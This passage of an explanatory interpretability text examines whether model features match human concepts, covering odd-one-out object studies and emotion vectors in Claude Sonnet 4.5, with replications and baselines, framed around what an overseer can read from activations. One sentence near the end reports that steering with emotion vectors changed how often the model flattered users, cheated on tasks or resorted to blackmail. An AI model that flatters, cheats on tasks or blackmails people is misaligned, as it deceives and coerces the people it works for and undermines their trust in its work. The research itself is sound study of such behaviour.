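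Even then, the feature might represent distress, urgency or the risk of losing a customer, since an apology suits all of these. The developer can copy values from messages that are sad or urgent but not angry, and check whether the model's reply changes in the same way. As with confounds, this test can rule out only the rival labels the developer has thought of.

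## Comparisons with human judgements of objects and emotions

A test of one feature, such as the test for a customer's anger, can't show whether the model relates that feature to others as people relate the corresponding concepts. Testing that requires data on human judgements of how the concepts are related. Researchers have such data for everyday objects and for emotions, and have compared models with both.

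### The odd-one-out task

A person sees three objects, such as a dog, a fox and a fire engine, and picks the one least like the other two. The person isn't told which properties to consider, and the third object can change which ones matter. The similarity of two objects is how often people keep them together across many third objects.

The largest collection of such choices covers 1,854 objects. These can form 1.06 billion triplets, so researchers sample the triplets. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* reports that the human data consist of 4.7 million responses from 12,340 people, which cover about 0.44 per cent of the total.

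To find the properties behind the choices, researchers give each object a list of weights w, one for each of a set of unknown dimensions. The predicted probability that people keep objects i and j together, and reject k, is

P = exp(wᵢ·wⱼ) / [exp(wᵢ·wⱼ) + exp(wᵢ·wₖ) + exp(wⱼ·wₖ)]

where wᵢ·wⱼ is the inner product of two lists. Suppose there are two dimensions, "animal" and "red", and the weights are (2, 0) for the dog, (1.5, 1) for the fox and (0, 2) for the fire engine. The inner products are 3 for dog and fox, 2 for fox and fire engine, and 0 for dog and fire engine. The formula then predicts that people will reject the fire engine 71 per cent of the time and the dog 26 per cent of the time.

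The weights start at random, and a program adjusts them to predict the recorded choices. They can't be negative, so one property can't cancel another. Most must be close to zero, because an object has only a few of the properties. As with an SAE, the dimensions have no names, so people name them by looking at the objects with the largest weights on each.

### Language models that answer the same questions

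Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, gave the task to two models that are now old. GPT-3.5 read a description of each object, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 saw a picture. Each made about 4.7 million choices, on the same triplets that people had judged. The researchers then derived dimensions from each model's choices:

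| | GPT-3.5 | Gemini | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own choices predicted from 66 dimensions | 56.7% | 63.4% | 64.1% |
| Noise ceiling for those predictions | 65.1% | 73.8% | 67.2% |
| Objects placed in the right category | 83.4% | 78.3% | 87.1% |

Guessing would predict a third of the choices. The last row gives the results of a simple classifier that used the dimensions to sort 1,112 objects into 18 categories, where guessing would be right about 10 per cent of the time. Du and colleagues chose the number 66 to match the human data, so it does not count as a point of agreement. Beyond about 60 dimensions, though, the predictions hardly improved for the models or for people.

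People and the models seemed to share many dimensions, including ones for animals, food, electronics and transport. People also had dimensions for white, red, black, tubular and spherical things that the models lacked, although some of Gemini's dimensions reflected colour or shape. The models had narrower categories, such as vegetables, headwear and livestock, where people seemed to use broader ones, such as food. These comparisons depend on the names the researchers gave the dimensions. They acknowledge that they gave each dimension only one interpretation although it combines several attributes, so a dimension that appears to be missing may be present under another name.

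A more serious limitation for an overseer is that these dimensions come from the models' answers, not their activations. Du and colleagues checked how far the two agree in open models, using 48 objects. They computed one set of similarities from a model's choices and another from the cosine similarity of its activations:

| Correlation between | Llama 3.1 | Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Choices and activations | 0.55 | 0.38 |
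| Choices and human judgements | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| Activations and human judgements | 0.49 | 0.42 |

Qwen2-VL's answers were much more human-like than its activations would suggest. This can happen because a model can base its answer on features that explain little of the variance in its activations, and cosine similarity gives such features little weight. Human-like answers are therefore weak evidence that the features an overseer reads are arranged in a human-like way.

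### Dimensions from a vision network's activations

Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, started instead from the activations of VGG-16, a network trained to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. They recorded its second-to-last layer for 24,102 images of the same 1,854 objects. For each of 20 million triplets of images, they computed the inner product of every pair of activations and counted the image outside the pair with the largest inner product as the odd one out. The same fitting procedure gave 70 dimensions for the network and 68 for people.

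The network's overall similarity matrix had a correlation of 0.55 with the human one. To explain this, Mahner and colleagues matched each human dimension with the network dimension whose weights correlated with it best. A few pairs reached correlations of 0.80, and the rest declined gradually. These few good matches could not explain the overall agreement, because 40 of the network's dimensions were needed to account for 95 per cent of it.

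Two raters, who didn't know which dimensions came from people, judged whether each dimension was mainly about appearance, mainly about meaning, or a mixture. Most human dimensions were about meaning. A much larger share of the network's dimensions were about appearance or mixed, and four other networks showed the same difference. The difference was smaller in CLIP, which learns from images paired with text.

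This is compatible with Du and colleagues' finding that colour and shape were more prominent in people's dimensions than in the models', because the two studies compared people with different kinds of model. People rely more on meaning than a network trained only on photographs does, but more on appearance than a language model does. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar gap for about 4,442 words. Language models matched people on features that do not depend on the senses or movement, but not on those that do. Access to images doesn't necessarily close the gap, since Gemini had it and still lacked several of the human dimensions.

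In a study by Mahner and colleagues, a direct comparison with people revealed errors in the labels of a network's dimensions that checks centred on what most strongly drives a dimension had missed. The researchers first used three common interpretability methods: making heat maps of the image regions that drove a dimension, generating images that maximised it, and changing the colour, shape or background of existing images. The results largely supported the labels. For a network dimension that looked like "animal", they then looked for images with a high value on the human "animal" dimension and a low value on the network's, and the reverse. The human dimension consistently represented animals, including some for which the network's value was very low. The network's dimension was also high for cages, mesh and some natural objects. Similarly, a network dimension for string was also high for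 other thin, curved things.

### What the object studies support

The relation claim has some support for objects, mostly at the level of broad categories. The correlation of 0.55 compares activations with human choices, so it tests the claim more directly than the language models' answers do. But a network could achieve a fair correlation just by separating animals, foods and vehicles. To test finer relations, researchers would have to compute the correlation within one category, such as animals.

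*Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* (2026) also suggests that the agreement is coarse. It split the activations of 162 vision models into dimensions and measured how consistently each one recurred in other models. The more widely shared half of each model's dimensions predicted 42 per cent of people's odd-one-out choices, and the other half predicted 37 per cent. Guessing would get 33 per cent right. The shared dimensions mostly distinguished between categories, while the others varied more within them. Both percentages are low, so even the shared dimensions capture only part of how people compare objects.

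The cages are evidence against the label claim for the "animal" dimension, although the label fits many images. The origin claim is easy to accept for the language models' choices, because an untrained model could not answer the questions. It is less certain for VGG-16, because photographs of similar objects share colours and textures that even an untrained network may preserve. Deriving dimensions from an untrained VGG-16 would show how much training contributed.

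Neither study supports the use claim. Mahner and colleagues removed dimensions one at a time to see which mattered for each choice, but they removed them from their own fitted summary, not from the network. They had also computed the choices from the network's activations rather than having the network make them.

### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) computes vectors for 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "desperate" and "calm", from the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers had the model write paragraph-long stories in which a character experiences each emotion, with 12 stories per emotion on each of 100 topics, or 205,200 in total. They then ran the stories through the model and averaged the activations in each story from the 50th token onwards, by which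 point the emotion should be apparent. The vector for an emotion is the average over its stories minus the average over all emotions.

Because every emotion had the same 100 topics, differences in topic should mostly cancel. Other influences remained, so the researchers also recorded activations on emotionally neutral transcripts. They found the main directions along which these varied, took enough of them to explain half the variance, and removed them from each emotion vector v:

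v′ = v − (v·u₁)u₁ − (v·u₂)u₂ − … − (v·uₖ)uₖ

Each u is one of the neutral directions and has length 1. If v is (3, 4) and neutral text varies only along the second unit, v′ is (3, 0). The main findings also held without this step.

The procedure can remove only confounds that vary in neutral text. If frightened characters in the stories usually have racing hearts and sad ones usually sit by windows, these details will stay in the vectors, because neutral transcripts rarely contain them. Sofroniew and colleagues acknowledge that some confounds from the stories probably remain.

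### Agreement with human ratings of emotion

Psychologists often describe emotions by their valence (how pleasant they are) and arousal (how activated or calm the person is). Joy has positive valence and high arousal, and gloom has negative valence and low arousal. To test whether the 171 vectors followed this pattern, Sofroniew and colleagues found the directions along which the vectors varied most, without using human ratings.

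The first direction accounted for 26 per cent of the variance among the vectors and the second for 15 per cent. Across the 45 emotions with human ratings, position along the first direction correlated with rated valence at 0.81, and position along the second correlated with rated arousal at 0.66. Similar emotions, such as fear and anxiety, had similar vectors, while the vectors for joy and sadness pointed in roughly opposite directions.

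This is direct evidence for the relation claim, since it compares features with ratings from people. But it is again coarse, because the two directions leave 59 per cent of the variance among the vectors untested. Fear and anger are both unpleasant and highly activated, so a model could confuse them and still do well on both correlations. A model that tracked only how pleasant an emotion is could reach 0.81 on the first. A finer test would have people rate how different each pair of emotions is, then compare their ratings with the distances between the vectors, perhaps among unpleasant emotions only.

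### The same analysis in another model

Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated the analysis on Gemma 2 27B, a base model that Google trained to predict text but not to act as an assistant. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 205,200 new stories for the replication, which otherwise followed the original procedure wherever Anthropic had described it.

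The first direction accounted for 26.7 per cent of the variance and had a correlation of 0.72 with human valence ratings. The second accounted for 13.4 per cent and had a correlation of 0.67 with human arousal ratings. None of 5,000 random shuffles of the ratings produced a correlation as strong as either of these. The pattern therefore isn't unique to Claude or to training as an assistant, although both models processed stories that Claude had written.

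More of Gemma's vectors were on the unpleasant side of the first direction than on the pleasant side (93 against 78) because the word list contains more unpleasant emotions than pleasant ones. Hollowell tested whether the model was also biased towards negative emotions, using a larger set of human valence ratings that covered 161 of the words. If Gemma's positions had followed the ratings, 101 of these emotions would have been on the unpleasant side, but only 88 were. There was therefore no sign that Gemma placed emotions further towards the unpleasant side than people did.

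The arousal result also depends on which emotions are included. When Hollowell repeated the analysis with random sets of 27 emotions, the typical correlation between the second direction and arousal fell from 0.67 to 0.43. In two thirds of the sets, another direction matched arousal better. Changing the emotions changes the directions of greatest variance, even though the model's activations are the same. Arousal also matched the second direction consistently only in later layers. Hollowell therefore does not count the arousal finding as replicated, despite a correlation almost identical to Anthropic's. The valence finding held across both emotion sets and layers.

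On natural text, how often two of Gemma's emotion vectors were active together had a correlation of 0.907 with how similar their directions were. This correlation is less informative than its size suggests, because two vectors that point in nearly the same direction will be active together on almost any text. If activations varied equally in every direction, the agreement would be perfect whatever the vectors meant.

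### How much is already in the words

Valence is also easy to find in much simpler systems. GloVe is an older method that gives each word a fixed list of numbers based on which words it occurs with, so "fine" has the same list in "a fine day" and "a parking fine". *Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space* (Plisiecki, 2026) used these lists to predict human ratings of 13,915 English words. For valence, the predictions had a correlation of 0.73 with the human ratings, about the same as Gemma's 0.72 and not far below Claude's 0.81.

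These figures are not directly comparable, mainly because Plisiecki fitted the GloVe direction to the ratings. The regression combined 18 components of the vectors in the proportions that best predicted valence. The emotion studies used the direction of greatest variance without fitting it to ratings. For example, if valence were the sum of two uncorrelated components with equal variance, either component alone would have a correlation of 0.71 with valence, while a regression on both would reach 1.

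Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, show how much fitting can matter in practice. They made vectors for 27 emotions in Llama 3.1 8B and compared them with the model's own ratings of valence and arousal, which were close to human ones:

| | Best single direction | Regression on several directions |
|---|---|---|
| Valence | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Arousal | 0.54 | 0.87 |

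Some of the gain may be overfitting, since a regression on several components can match ratings of only 27 emotions partly by chance. When Sun and colleagues applied their fitted directions to 44,728 single words, the correlations with human ratings were 0.71 for valence and 0.23 for arousal. Overfitting is not a concern for the GloVe figure, because 18 components can't fit much noise in 13,915 ratings.

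The choice of words also makes the comparison harder. Most emotion words are clearly pleasant or unpleasant, while a general vocabulary includes many neutral words such as "shelf". A wider spread of valence usually raises a correlation, which favours the emotion studies. We therefore can't tell from correlations of 0.73 and 0.81 whether Claude represents valence better than GloVe does.

Hollowell provides a fairer baseline by averaging Gemma's token embeddings, which take no account of context, over the same stories and repeating the whole analysis, again without fitting anything to the ratings:

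| Correlation with human ratings | Embeddings only | Two thirds of the way through Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Valence, first direction | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Arousal, second direction | 0.18 | 0.67 |

Much of the valence pattern is therefore present before the model processes a sentence. Sofroniew and colleagues expected this, noting that simple embeddings of the stories, or even of the emotion words, might show a similar structure.

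Both baselines weaken the case that the valence direction comes from sophisticated processing in the model. They don't show that the model learned nothing, since GloVe vectors and Gemma's embeddings are also products of training. But some of the pattern may come from the stories alone. Stories about joy and stories about happiness share words such as "smiled" and "laughed", so their averages would be similar even if each token had a random vector. Running the stories through an untrained copy of Gemma would measure how much of the pattern arises this way. The increases from the embeddings to the later layers are better evidence for the origin claim, especially for arousal, although the arousal result is less stable.

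### A dangerous dose

The best evidence for the origin claim comes from a test that changes only the dose in a user's message. Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude a message from a user who feels great after taking Tylenol, a painkiller, and wants help getting more. The user has taken 1,000 mg, a safe dose, in one version and 8,000 mg, a life-threatening dose, in the other. The model's early layers showed no clear difference between the messages. In later layers, the "terrified" vector was more active for the larger dose, especially just before the model's reply.

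To produce this result, the model has to combine the number with what it has learned about the drug. Neither an untrained network nor a fixed list of numbers for each word could do that. Counting emotional words can't explain the result either, because the words are the same and the user is cheerful in both versions.

The same test only partly supports the claim that the vector represents terror. The vector might represent danger instead, since a large overdose is both dangerous and terrifying to anyone who understands it. A developer could distinguish the two by testing the vector on one case where a person is terrified of a harmless moth and another where a person is unaware of a gas leak.

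The label also doesn't identify whose emotion the vector represents. In eight prompts written so that the user's emotion would differ from that of a suitable reply, the vectors' values at the end of the user's message correlated only weakly (r = 0.11) with their values just before the reply. The values just before the reply predicted its emotional content well (r = 0.87). Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that the vectors track whichever emotion is relevant at that point in the text. An active "afraid" vector may therefore reflect the user's emotion, a character's emotion or the tone of the next sentence, so an overseer should not read it as a lasting state of the model.

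The researchers looked for a lasting emotional state by training a probe on dialogues in which characters showed, hid or didn't mention their emotions. On new dialogues with hidden emotions, the probe identified the correct emotion from 15 options 76 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for guessing. But the natural passages that activated it most had little recognisable emotional content, so the researchers suspect that it had learned quirks of the training dialogues.

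The original vectors did better on natural text, at least in Gemma, where the passages that activated them most were usually emotional. They were worse at separating related emotions. Hollowell collected the 20 strongest passages for each of 16 fear-related vectors. These 320 results came from only 72 different places in the text, many of which described physical signs of fear. The vectors for "on edge" and "unnerved" shared 19 of their 20 passages. This evidence supports labels such as "fear" more than separate labels for each of these words.

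### Steering the model's preferences

To test the use claim, Sofroniew and colleagues listed 64 activities, ranging from being trusted with something important to helping to defraud elderly people. They asked Claude to choose between every pair and converted its choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players. The "blissful" vector tended to be more active for activities with higher scores (r = 0.71), and the "hostile" vector for those with lower scores (r = −0.74).

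They then added one emotion vector at a time to the activations on half of the activities and left the rest unchanged. Adding "blissful" raised an activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had been evenly matched with another would win about 77 per cent of the time after "blissful" was added and 15 per cent after "hostile" was added. Across 35 emotions, the size of the effect correlated closely with how well the vector had originally predicted preferences (r = 0.85).

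This supports the claim that the model uses these representations more strongly than any correlation with human ratings could, though the usual doubts about steering apply. The added vectors were half as long as the average activation, which is a large change. The experiment also can't show that the model uses 35 separate emotions. Pleasant emotions raised preferences and unpleasant ones lowered them, so a single valence direction, present to some degree in every vector, could produce the whole pattern.

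In other experiments in the same work, steering with a vector made the model write text that fitted the emotion, and some vectors changed how often it flattered users, cheated on tasks or resorted to blackmail. To test whether the model distinguishes fear from other unpleasant emotions, a developer could steer it separately with "afraid" and "angry", which are about equally unpleasant, in a dispute with a user. If the model backs down when steered with "afraid" and argues when steered with "angry", valence alone can't explain the difference.
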